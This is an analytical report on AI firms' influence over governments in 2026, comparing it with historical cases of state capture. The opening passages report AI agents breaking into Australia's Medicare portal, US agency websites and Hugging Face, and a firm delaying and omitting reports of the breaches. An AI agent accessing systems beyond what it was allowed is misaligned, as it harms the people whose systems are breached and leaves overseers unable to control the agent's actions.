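In June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI broke into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), a commentary very critical of the firms, OpenAI learned of the breach in August but told the government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Days later OpenAI published a list of incidents that left this one out. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

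The delay arose because OpenAI didn't know until August what its agent had done, and then didn't tell the government once it knew. A legal deadline for reporting would shorten only the second part of the delay. New York's 72-hour limit would have required OpenAI to report by 3 September at the latest, but California's 15-day limit might not have expired by the time it did report. Both laws require reports to state officials, not to Australia, and they might not count a breach with minor effects as a critical safety incident.

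OpenAI failed to notice when its agents accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions. Regulators that rely on firms to report incidents will miss any that the firms miss, so they also need outsiders who can look for them.

Officials probably know least about the models that firms have not released. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their firms' most powerful unreleased models can no longer be made public safely. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs too much computing power to be practical, but it worried cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency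 group. The public learned about it because Anthropic chose to announce it.

California's law fills part of this gap. It requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their AI models, though the firms carry out those assessments themselves.

Government evaluators have mostly relied on the firms' cooperation. In August 2024, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. Such agreements let evaluators test the models a firm shows them, but not search for models it hasn't mentioned. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission legal power to demand documents and conduct its own evaluations of models, but the Act may not cover models that a firm uses only internally.

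President Trump has said that inspecting AI models is hard, and has given this as a reason to leave it to the firms. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes him telling reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Inspection is hard, but the British institute's staff test leading models, so governments can evidently learn to do some of it.

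Employees sometimes see a danger before any evaluator does. In July OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Months earlier, staff had warned managers that OpenAI wasn't monitoring new models well enough during tests. The managers had replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. The public learned of these warnings from the New York Times.

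### What the firms signed at the White House

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six firms (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a one-page accord on AI safety. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, describes the accord's four terms.

1. An external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the firm's systems for controlling and monitoring its AI work as intended.
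2. An independent committee of the firm's board receives reports from the internal and external auditors and from the teams that run the controls.
3. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
4. An internal team checks that all these controls work.

The accord contains no sanctions. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no announced way to enforce it. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, spoke of consequences for firms that broke it but didn't say what they would be. The auditors report to each firm's own board, and Görgen points out that no public authority receives their findings. If an auditor found a serious fault and the board ignored it, the government might never find out.

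This was regulation by consent, but that doesn't show the firms could have blocked rules they opposed. The government never tried to impose such rules, because Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress couldn't agree on any. Basu notes that the accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

The firms are also writing rules of their own. Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a private body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Görgen reports that its tasks would include defining how firms report incidents. OpenAI would then help decide how quickly a firm must report a case like the Medicare breach.

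### Anthropic's draft law and the industry's lobbyists

Amodei had also taken suggestions for a law on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader, John Thune, the day before the accord. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

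The court requirement would have reversed the Polish arrangement by making the government, rather than the firm, wait for the courts. But it would also have made it harder for a president to punish a company for its opinions, and Anthropic had just spent months in court over what one judge found to be such a punishment.

Companies often give legislators draft laws, and a draft is not in itself evidence of capture. It would become a problem if Congress adopted one without the expertise to judge it. Congress had not done so by early December.

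The AI firms have also hired more lobbyists. The table shows what some of them spent on federal lobbying in 2026.

| Firm | Period | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–June | $2.22 million |
| Anthropic | January–June | $3.53 million |
| Microsoft | January–June | About $5 million |
| Google | January–June | About $6.5 million |
| Meta | July–September | $5.9 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia combined | July–September | About $7.5 million |

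Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending in the first half of the year and OpenAI nearly doubled its own, according to Financial Times figures reported in Norwegian in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reported that the two set a record of $3.17 million in the second quarter. Meta's figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

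POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by a government watchdog group, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61 percent more on lobbying in the third quarter than a year earlier. At that rate, they spend as much in four months as Congress gave the American institute for a year. Yet these sums are tiny for the firms. Anthropic spent less on lobbying in half a year than it takes in as revenue in half an hour, so it could easily spend a hundred times as much if it expected the lobbying to succeed.

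These totals don't show what the lobbyists asked for, and POGO notes that some firms favour more oversight. The totals also understate the industry's lobbying because they leave out trade associations. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in lobbying spending by eleven technology companies and their associations in the first quarter, although much of that lobbying concerned subjects other than AI.

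### What the election money bought

AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the November 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

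The money came from two networks that often opposed each other. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Amodei gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

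The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Bores finished second in the June Democratic primary, in which Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million to support him.

The campaign against Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law, is the clearest case so far of an AI group retaliating against someone who tried to regulate the industry. Other legislators may have taken it as a warning. Bores lost, but his supporters outspent his opponents by almost two to one, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The law also survived, though with lower fines than its sponsors first wanted.

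The networks became more cautious after that. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put most of its roughly $10 million for the general election into safe seats. The largest exception was South Carolina, where groups linked to it spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On election day, voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already admitted in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

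White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that groups backed by the two industries lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. This widely quoted total overstates the AI industry's defeat, because most of the money on the losing side came from cryptocurrency companies, which spent over $64 million on a single Senate race in Ohio. AI-funded groups also had some successes. For example, Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado, and he lost his seat.

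Public opinion probably explains much of the failure. In a CNN poll in September, more than three-quarters of Americans had fears about the growth of AI, and seven in ten opposed data centres near where they live (Rouhandeh 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). An unpopular industry gets less power for its money (a low φ in the Acemoglu–Robinson model), because a candidate who accepts its help may lose votes. The ballot measures also let people vote on a single question, a kind of vote Stigler thought would cost too much to hold often.

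Political spending may still buy influence in Congress even if it fails to change election results. White describes a strategy of giving small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, and they may still feel grateful. Anger about data centres also isn't the same as demand for safety laws, so a politician could satisfy local voters by blocking a data centre while leaving the firms free to train whatever models they like.

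### Rivals, investors and calls for regulation

Competition limits what any one firm can demand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index, although Anthropic's did better on tasks from Epoch's own work. Customers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led this group in early December.

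Open-weight models reduce the leading firms' leverage over governments, but they are harder to withdraw from use. An official can order a firm to remove a model from its own computers, but can't retrieve the copies people have downloaded.

The firms also depend on investors. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so it can meet these commitments only if it keeps growing quickly or raises much more money. Investors' mood can change quickly. The Nasdaq index fell 5.5 percent on 5 November (The Next Web, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*), and chip companies' shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*).

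Investors can restrain a firm by refusing to fund it after a scandal, but they also want growth, and a firm short of cash has more reason to rush its safety tests. Suppliers waiting for hundreds of billions of dollars from the firm would have reason to defend it against a regulator who wanted to slow it down.

A company that sells shares to the public comes under one strong regulator, the SEC. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the sale can't begin until the registration takes effect, and the SEC can influence when that happens. Anthropic first had to publish its finances and risks, much as companies in Poland had to publish a prospectus. No federal law required it to do anything similar before releasing a model.

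The firms themselves have asked for binding rules, and this is the hardest evidence to interpret. On 30 November Amodei called for a federal law that could include power to block a model, and Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because big firms could afford to comply and startups couldn't.

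Stigler's theory gives some support to this suspicion, since an industry often gains most from rules that keep out newcomers. But whether a rule keeps them out depends on its details. For example, the revenue threshold in the state laws exempts startups. An order to delay a new model would also hurt the leading firms most.

Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it slows down alone, so it would slow down only if everyone else had to. This could be another reason for a firm to want a law that restricts its own conduct.

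The firms' private actions are better evidence than their public appeals, but that evidence is mixed. Brockman signed a call for limits on AI but is also among the largest donors to a network that wants light regulation. Anthropic's draft bill gave the government less power to stop a model than Amodei seemed to want six weeks later. VandeHei and Allen point out that eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal, in September, there was still no new law. So the firms had not yet had to give anything up as a result of their requests.

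### Which post-communist conditions hold?

Some of the conditions that helped post-communist countries keep control are clearly present in the United States, where most of the leading firms are based. The table compares these conditions with the situation in late 2026.

| Condition | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong civil liberties | Present | Journalists, researchers and employees exposed failures that firms had missed or kept quiet |
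| Competitive elections | Present | Democrats won control of Congress in November |
| An opposition that accepts the basic economic system | Present | Both main parties accept private ownership and markets |
| Favourable starting conditions | Present | The country is rich and has long had courts and regulators |
| A capable state | Unclear | The government is powerful, but its AI institute is small |
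| An independent regulator with good information | Mostly absent | No federal body can demand access to internal models or license new ones |
| Supervision that keeps pace with change | Absent | Firms release new models within months, while Congress has passed no safety law |

The EU comes closer to having a regulator with legal powers, but it is far from the firms' headquarters and had few staff to oversee them in 2025. The UK's institute is skilled but has no power to punish firms.

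*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centres with helping Democrats in key races. A new majority could pass a safety law, but the president could veto it.

AI firms only partly resemble Hellman's early winners. Like the oil trader who profited from a fixed domestic price, they gain from a gap, because regulation moves more slowly than the technology. But the trader wanted the price to stay fixed, whereas some AI firms say they want regulation to catch up. AI firms also finance opposite sides in elections, so they don't form a single lobby.

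### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike the Russian groups, AI firms mostly built their own assets with private money, although they also drew on publicly funded research and other people's writing. With no rigged auction to investigate and no stolen property for a court to return, a government that wanted to reduce their power would have to change the rules for the future.

Most of the influence described here was also legal and open to public inspection. The lobbying and election records don't show AI firms paying officials illegally, so they aren't evidence of state capture under the original definition. Under the wider definition, it is unclear whether state capture has occurred, because the president's own views or divisions in Congress could explain the lack of a federal law as easily as the industry's influence could.

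The governments overseeing AI firms are also much stronger than Russia's was. Russia's eight largest business groups had more revenue than its government, but the US government collects more than $5 trillion a year. Alphabet's revenue is about 8 percent of that, and Anthropic's is a little over 1 percent even if it keeps up its third-quarter sales for a full year. American courts and tax offices work, whereas Russia's in 1995 were weak and easy to corrupt.

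But post-communist experience may also understate the danger. An oil company's output rises by a few percent in a normal year, so a government that misjudged an oligarch usually had years to correct the mistake, while an AI firm's models can improve greatly in months. Putin could also jail Khodorkovsky and seize his company because no court would stop him. American courts can stop a president who tries to punish a firm without legal authority, as one did for Anthropic. Officials who respect those courts therefore need laws giving them power over AI firms to be in place before an emergency, and in late 2026 federal officials had few such laws.

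## How have societies won back control, and at what cost?

Governments have sometimes beaten companies and business families that had grown too powerful, but the public did not always benefit. The table compares five such efforts in four countries.

| Case | What triggered it | Who acted | Main tool | Time taken | Who held power afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian oligarchs | Critical television and money for opposition parties | The president and prosecutors | Criminal charges and tax claims | 2000–2006 | The president and his officials |
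| Standard Oil, United States | Press exposure and rivals' complaints | The Justice Department and the courts | Antitrust law | 1906–1911 | The same shareholders, through separate companies |
| Electricity holding companies, United States | Abuses and investors' losses in the Depression | Congress and a regulator | A law on how firms may be structured | 1935–1961 | Mostly regional companies under public regulators |
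| The Guptas and President Zuma, South Africa | An official report and leaked emails | An ombudsman, the courts and the governing party | A binding order for a public inquiry | 2016–2022 | The same party under a new leader |
| Ukrainian oligarchs | The president's campaign against them, then war | The president and parliament | A law on named individuals, then wartime powers | Law passed in 2021, register postponed | The wartime government |

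### How Putin defeated the oligarchs

Putin had already shown the leading oligarchs what a critic could expect when he offered them his bargain in July 2000. Vladimir Gusinsky's channel, NTV, had criticized the war in Chechnya, and in June prosecutors jailed him for three days on a fraud charge. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Gusinskiy v. Russia* (2004), the acting press minister then offered to drop the charge if Gusinsky sold his company, Media Most, to the state-controlled gas company Gazprom at a price Gazprom would choose.

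Gusinsky signed the sale contract on 20 July. An annex, which the minister also signed, made the sale depend on the prosecution ending and barred the company's owners and managers from discrediting state institutions. Six days later the investigator closed the case, citing the transfer of shares as a sign of Gusinsky's "sincere repentance".

Gusinsky then left for Spain, and his company refused to complete the sale because he had signed under duress. But Gazprom was also the company's main creditor. It pursued the debts through the courts, occupied NTV's headquarters in April 2001 and soon closed a newspaper and a magazine known for criticizing the government, according to CPJ's *European Court of Human Rights condemns Russia in media case* (2004). The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2004 that the authorities had used the prosecution to intimidate Gusinsky. Russia had to pay €88,000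 for his legal costs, but Gazprom kept NTV.

Boris Berezovsky's channel, ORT, attacked Putin's slow response when the submarine *Kursk* sank in August 2000. Berezovsky left Russia later that year and sold his stake in ORT to Roman Abramovich, who let the state control the channel.

Mikhail Khodorkovsky stayed, criticized corruption in Putin's administration and supported opposition parties. Police arrested him in October 2003. Tax officials then claimed billions of dollars from his oil company, Yukos, and in December 2004 the state auctioned its main production business. A two-week-old company with about $358 of capital won with a bid of $9.3 billion, less than half the business's value in one appraisal. The state oil company Rosneft soon bought the winning company. The sale resembled the rigged auctions of 1995, except that the state was now the buyer.

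International judges did not fully agree about Yukos. The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the company's rights but had not misused legal proceedings to destroy it (*European Court finds Russia did not misuse legal proceedings to destroy YUKOS*, 2011). An arbitration tribunal ruled in 2014 that Russia had acted unlawfully and owed the former shareholders compensation. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld that award in October 2025, when it exceeded $65 billion with interest, according to OSW's *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025). By then, the shareholders' main successes in collecting it had been selling some trademarks for €1.6 million and getting a plot of land in London seized.

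### What Russians got in return

Many Russians wanted action against the oligarchs. In a July 2003 poll cited by Guriev and Rachinsky, 88 percent thought all large fortunes had illegal origins, and 77 percent wanted to revise the results of privatization at least partly. But the attack on Yukos scared investors and shifted bargaining power from the oligarchs to officials who were as corrupt as before. In 2003 oligarchs gave the ruling party $150 million. They also donated $10 million each towards renovating a palace in St Petersburg. The renovation cost $300 million, although a private firm had offered to do it for $56 million.

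After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, prosecutors began to take companies on a large scale, although Guriev and Rachinsky had expected that other oligarchs would face only the threat of losing theirs. OSW's *Putin's elite divides the spoils in Russia* cites a law firm's estimate that the state had seized assets worth 3.9 trillion roubles, or about $50 billion, by June 2025. Prosecutors reported taking 2.5 trillion roubles' worth in 2025 alone, including 32 strategic enterprises, according to TASS's *Russia recovers 32 oil, gas, transport infrastructure enterprises in 2025*. These totals are rough, because Russia has no central register of seized assets and some courts hear the cases behind closed doors. The prosecutors also gained influence. Their office had once ranked as the weakest of Russia's four main security agencies, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

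In *The Disposable Oligarchs* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Christopher Hartwell and Tricia Olsen argue that this fits a general pattern in which rich people who help a strong ruler often become targets later. A ruler who wants full control has to remove independent centres of power, and a large private fortune is one of them. They find similar cases in Saudi Arabia and Turkey, and they warn the American technology executives who sat close to President Trump at his second inauguration. According to a summary by ZHAW, the Swiss university where Hartwell works, businesses can limit the danger by defending democratic institutions.

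The argument fits Gusinsky and Berezovsky well, since both had used their channels to help Yeltsin and then lost them to his chosen successor. It fits less well the many Russian tycoons who kept their fortunes for decades by staying out of politics. It is also too early to test the argument on American technology firms. Anthropic, which Trump's administration punished in 2026, had refused the government's terms.

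The oligarchs who remained in Russia could not protect each other. Stanislav Markus, who studies Russian business, argues that they can't confront Putin together because they compete for favours from the state. American AI firms have a similar weakness. When the Defense Department dropped Anthropic, rival firms supplied the department instead.

### What changed when Standard Oil broke up

The American government broke up Standard Oil without taking any of its property. States had been suing the company since the early 1880s, and the journalist Ida Tarbell made the company a national issue with a series of articles on its methods. The Justice Department sued in 1906. In May 1911 the Supreme Court gave Standard Oil six months to split into more than thirty companies. Its shareholders received shares in all of them, so the same people still owned the whole business.

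Standard Oil's shareholders did very well out of the breakup. John D. Rockefeller, the company's founder, was worth about $300 million when the court ruled and more than $900 million by the end of 1913, according to the Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*. Customers did less well, as gasoline rose from 9.5 cents a gallon in October 1911 to 17 cents in January 1913, and kerosene, which people burned in lamps, rose from 6 cents in 1911 to 9 cents in 1913.

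The break-up probably did not cause these increases, since Americans were buying cars so fast that refineries could not produce enough gasoline. But there is little sign that it lowered prices. *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (Crandall, 2001) argues that the break-up came too late to matter. Rivals had already grown around new oil fields in Texas, Oklahoma and California, and Standard Oil's share of American refining capacity had fallen from 82 to 64 percent in about twelve years.

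Crandall was a consultant to Microsoft while it was fighting its own break-up, and the Cato Institute is a libertarian group that opposes most antitrust action. Even so, the Cato essay contains some of the best evidence in favour of breaking up Standard Oil. A chemist at Standard Oil's Indiana company had found a way to more than double the gasoline from a barrel of crude oil. Headquarters thought it foolhardy to build the process at full scale, but the Indiana company went ahead once it was independent, and the other companies later copied it.

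Competition between the companies also grew, but slowly. *The Growth of Competition Among the Standard Oil Companies* (1967) describes how they expanded beyond their original sales territories over the next fifty years. By then, eight of them were among the eighteen largest oil companies in the country.

The Cato essay also points out that Tarbell's brother was an officer of a rival oil company and gave her inside information. This connection doesn't make her articles wrong, but it is a warning that competitors can use antitrust law to attack a firm that is simply better than they are.

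Crandall and the Cato Institute judge the case by prices, output and wealth, and neither measures Standard Oil's political influence. The break-up may have reduced that influence by giving each company its own managers, who could disagree about what to ask of politicians. Any such effect was probably small at first, because the same shareholders owned all the companies.

### How the 1935 law took apart the electricity pyramids

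Congress went further with electricity. Holding companies own shares in other companies, and in 1931 the 40 largest controlled 89 percent of American power output. Some utilities had ten or more layers of owners above them.

These pyramids let one investor control a large business with little money. Suppose a power company's shares are worth $1 billion and half of them are enough to control it. Holding company A owns that half, worth $500 million. Company B owns half of A, worth $250 million, and company C owns half of B, worth $125 million. An investor can control the whole power company by buying half of C for $62.5 million, and each further layer would halve that price.

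The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 made these companies register with the SEC, which could limit each to a single region. A clause known as the "death sentence" also allowed the dissolution of any company that could not show within five years that it served an efficient local function (Karst, *Public Utility Holding Company Act 49 Stat. 803 (1935)*). Utilities had to keep other businesses separate so that they could not pay for risky ventures with money from customers who had no other supplier (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Public Utility Holding Company Act (PUHCA)*, 2002).

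The holding companies fought the Act in the courts for eleven years, and the one that led the fight did not finish breaking up until 1961, according to Encyclopedia.pub. Congress repealed the Act in 2005. Electricity became cheaper in the decades after 1935, but it had already been getting cheaper as power stations improved, so prices are weak evidence of what the Act achieved.

Its effect on ownership is clearer, although it didn't work alone. In *The Great Pyramids of America*, Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues (2015) attribute the decline of American business groups to a combination of reforms, including taxes on dividends between companies, higher estate taxes and better protection for investors. They also stress that public hostility to big business lasted long enough for the reforms to work. In an earlier version of the study, Kandel and Kosenko warned governments not to expect such policies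 to change ownership quickly.

### How South Africans exposed their president

South Africans had to win back control from President Jacob Zuma as well as from the Guptas, a business family allied with him. Zuma had put loyalists in charge of the prosecution service and large state companies, and he survived six motions of no confidence because his party's legislators stood by him.

The most effective check on President Zuma was South Africa's Public Protector, an independent ombudsman who investigates misconduct in government. In March 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled that the president had to obey the Public Protector's orders unless a court set them aside. That October, in her last days as Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela finished a report on Zuma and the Guptas. She ordered a public inquiry and required the chief justice, rather than Zuma, to choose the judge who would lead it.

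The timing mattered because Zuma had already appointed Madonsela's successor, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, whom Ismail names among the officials who shielded Zuma and his allies from accountability. If Madonsela had left the report unfinished, there might have been no inquiry.

Zuma challenged the order in court and lost in December 2017. By then journalists had published a huge collection of leaked Gupta emails. Reporters and civil society groups also helped stop two of the worst schemes. One was an overpriced nuclear power deal with the Russian state company Rosatom, and the other would have looted the fund, worth over 1 trillion rand, that invests public workers' pensions. In February 2018 Zuma's own party, the African National Congress (ANC), forced him to resign.

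South Africa's inquiry into state capture, led by Judge Raymond Zondo, heard more than 300 witnesses between 2018 and 2022 and cost about 1 billion rand. It found that the state had spent around 57 billion rand on tainted contracts. Three foreign firms that had worked on such contracts, ABB, SAP and McKinsey, agreed between 2022 and 2024 to pay South Africa about 5.8 billion rand. That is about a tenth of the tainted spending, though the state received something in return for part of the rest.

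Prosecutors had much less success. An inquiry can't convict anyone, and the prosecution service had lost many of its best people under Zuma. The first major trial linked to the Guptas ended in April 2023 without a conviction. Police in Dubai arrested two of the three Gupta brothers, but a court there refused to extradite them. Zuma went to prison in 2021, for refusing to testify to the inquiry rather than for corruption. He served about two months. More than 350 people died in the riots that followed his arrest.

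South Africans recovered their institutions without giving anyone new powers, but the ANC, which had protected Zuma, stayed in government. Ismail finds that the conditions behind state capture seldom change when a captured leader falls, so corruption tends to continue, though less intensely. Voters took away the ANC's majority in 2024, and a new party led by Zuma came third.

### Why Ukraine's law worried the lawyers

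Ukraine's oligarchs owned the main television channels and financed political parties. Markus and Charnysh found in *Oligarchs, State, and Wealth Defense in Unconsolidated Democracies* that both practices protected the oligarchs' fortunes, but holding public office did not.

The 2021 law targeted the same kinds of influence. It defined an oligarch as someone who met three of four conditions: taking part in politics, having significant influence over the media, owning a monopoly and having assets worth more than about $80 million. The National Security and Defence Council, which the president chairs, would decide who belonged on a public register. People on it could not finance parties or buy large state companies, and officials had to report contacts with them.

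The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, objected to the Ukrainian law in 2023. It contrasted the law's "personal" approach with a "systemic" one that would use competition law, limits on media ownership, rules on party funding and independent courts. A limit on media ownership applies to everyone who owns too many channels, whereas the Ukrainian law let a body chaired by the president choose which owners to punish, and some of them owned channels that criticized him.

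The law had some effect before anyone was on the register. Petro Poroshenko, a former president, gave up two channels in 2021, and Rinat Akhmetov, the country's richest man, handed his broadcasting licences to the state in 2022. After the commission's criticism, the government postponed the register.

The war did more than the law to weaken the oligarchs. Russian forces destroyed Akhmetov's steelworks in Mariupol, and the main TV channels merged their news into a single broadcast with government support. In November 2022 the state used wartime powers to take over several strategic companies, including an oil producer partly owned by the oligarch Ihor Kolomoisky.

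Much of the Ukrainian oligarchs' influence passed to the president's office while martial law prevented elections. In July 2025 parliament put the two main anti-corruption agencies under the control of the prosecutor general, whom the president nominates. Thousands of people protested, European governments objected, and parliament restored the agencies' independence nine days later. Ukrainians, unlike Russians, could still force their government to reverse a decision.

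### When a recovery strengthens the ruler

A state strong enough to break a firm can also take the firm's power for itself. Whether it does seems to depend largely on who gets the assets, because a government that keeps what it confiscates has a reason to confiscate more. When American courts broke up Standard Oil, its existing shareholders kept ownership of the companies, and the SEC took no power stations for the state when it broke up the utility holding companies. In Russia, state companies got NTV and the main part of Yukos.

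It also matters whether the firm can appeal to a court that might rule against the government. Standard Oil and the electricity companies could, and Zuma could when he challenged the inquiry. Gusinsky had to go to a court in another country, which took more than three years to decide and could not return his channel. Some Russian oligarchs were partly responsible for this, since they had preferred weak courts in the 1990s.

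Lawful methods are slower than coercion. Gazprom took control of the television channel NTV ten months after the arrest of its owner, Vladimir Gusinsky, while the Standard Oil case took almost five years and the electricity break-ups took 26. A government facing a dangerous firm will therefore feel strong pressure to use coercion.

These are only a few cases, and Russia and the United States differed in much more than their methods. Putin might have become as powerful without the oligarchs' companies. But by taking control of national television, he removed one of the few institutions that could have resisted him, and the later seizures gave him more to give to people loyal to him.

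### Would nationalizing an AI firm help?

Nationalization could stop a firm from using its best models for its own ends. It would also remove the commercial pressure to rush safety tests, although competition with other countries might create similar pressure. A government might have no better option if a firm had developed a dangerous internal model and refused to cooperate.

But an AI firm could strengthen a ruler more than an oil company or a television channel can. Rosneft gave Putin money, and NTV helped him control the news, but neither could replace his officials and soldiers, which Davidson and colleagues fear AI could do. Nationalization would also remove the firm's ability to refuse government demands. Anthropic could decline to let the military use its model for mass surveillance of Americans, but a state-owned firm's managers would answer to the government that wanted the surveillance.

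American law makes a sudden takeover difficult. In April 1952 President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do this without Congress, and the owners got their mills back. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. At a valuation of $2 trillion, buying Anthropic would cost about 40 percent of a year's federal revenue. A government could avoid much of that cost by controlling the firm through orders and contracts instead, but Congress would then have less to vote on and courts would have less to review.

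Public ownership can also be temporary. The American government took about 60 percent of General Motors in 2009, when the carmaker was bankrupt, and had sold its last shares by the end of 2013 at a loss of more than $10 billion. A president who controlled the world's most capable AI would have far more reason to keep it than anyone in Washington had to keep a carmaker.

Breaking up an AI firm would avoid concentrating its power in the government, but American courts have rarely split up a single company that grew without mergers. Crandall found 95 civil monopolization cases between 1890 and 1996 that changed an industry's structure. Only three broke up a single firm whose position did not come from mergers or from coordinating prices with others. In another case, a judge refused to divide a shoe machinery maker because it had only one factory.

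If an AI firm were broken up, its best model would in some ways be easier to divide than a factory, because each new company could receive a full copy. The copies would start out equally capable, so the break-up would reduce any one company's lead over the others without making any of them less dangerous. More companies would also have to protect the model from theft. The firm's researchers and computing power would be harder to divide, so the new companies might progress more slowly.

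The length of court cases is a bigger obstacle. The US government sued IBM in 1969 for monopolizing the computer industry and dropped the case in 1982. By then, IBM no longer sold any of the products it had offered when the case began. AI models become outdated within months, so a court could spend years deciding how to divide a firm whose most important model did not exist when the case was filed.

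Nationalizing an AI firm would be less dangerous if Congress authorized it for a fixed period and courts could review how the government used the firm's models. The Russian method, in which a president threatens the owners with prosecution until they sell, would be much faster, but it would leave the president in control of the models with nobody in a position to object.

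## Which warning signs appear early enough to act on?

South Africa's inquiry into state capture began only after the Guptas had won their contracts, and Russia's audit office criticized the Sibneft auction two years after the sale. Kaufmann argues that preventing capture costs less and works more often than trying to undo it. Prevention requires warning signs that appear before a government loses control, that outsiders can measure, and that don't raise too many false alarms.

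### An index of state capture in 172 countries

Kaufmann's State Capture Index scores countries for 1996 to 2022. It combines 19 variables into three equally weighted components.

| Component | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Captured rule of law | Corruption in the legislature, courts, executive and media; a high court that lacks independence | Varieties of Democracy, a research project based largely on expert ratings |
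| Captured politics and policy | Political power of the rich; undisclosed campaign donations; vote buying; public spending that favours particular groups; whether leaders consult widely and justify their policies | Varieties of Democracy |
| Conditions that help captors | Weak accountability, regulation, rule of law and control of corruption; concentrated income and wealth | Worldwide Governance Indicators and World Inequality Database |

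Scores run from 0 (least captured) to 100 (most captured). The Nordic countries and the Netherlands do well on both this index and ordinary measures of corruption. The United States, Britain, Chile and Hungary do much worse on capture than on corruption, according to Kaufmann's summary of the results. The American score has risen substantially since 1996, most sharply from 2017. It caught up with Chile's before it began to fall again.

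Kaufmann considers differences of less than 5 to 8 points on the index immaterial, and the World Bank publishes margins of error for the governance indicators he uses. Some changes also have little to do with capture. Inequality makes up a sixth of the score, so a country that rose 30 points in the inequality ranking would gain about 5 points on the index even if nobody had influenced its laws.

The index is also slow because it averages three years at a time. If a country's score jumped by 15 points in the last year of a period, the average would rise by only 5. *On Corruption Measurement 'Futures'* (Kaufmann, 2025) still presented figures that ended in 2022, before AI firms became a major force in American elections.

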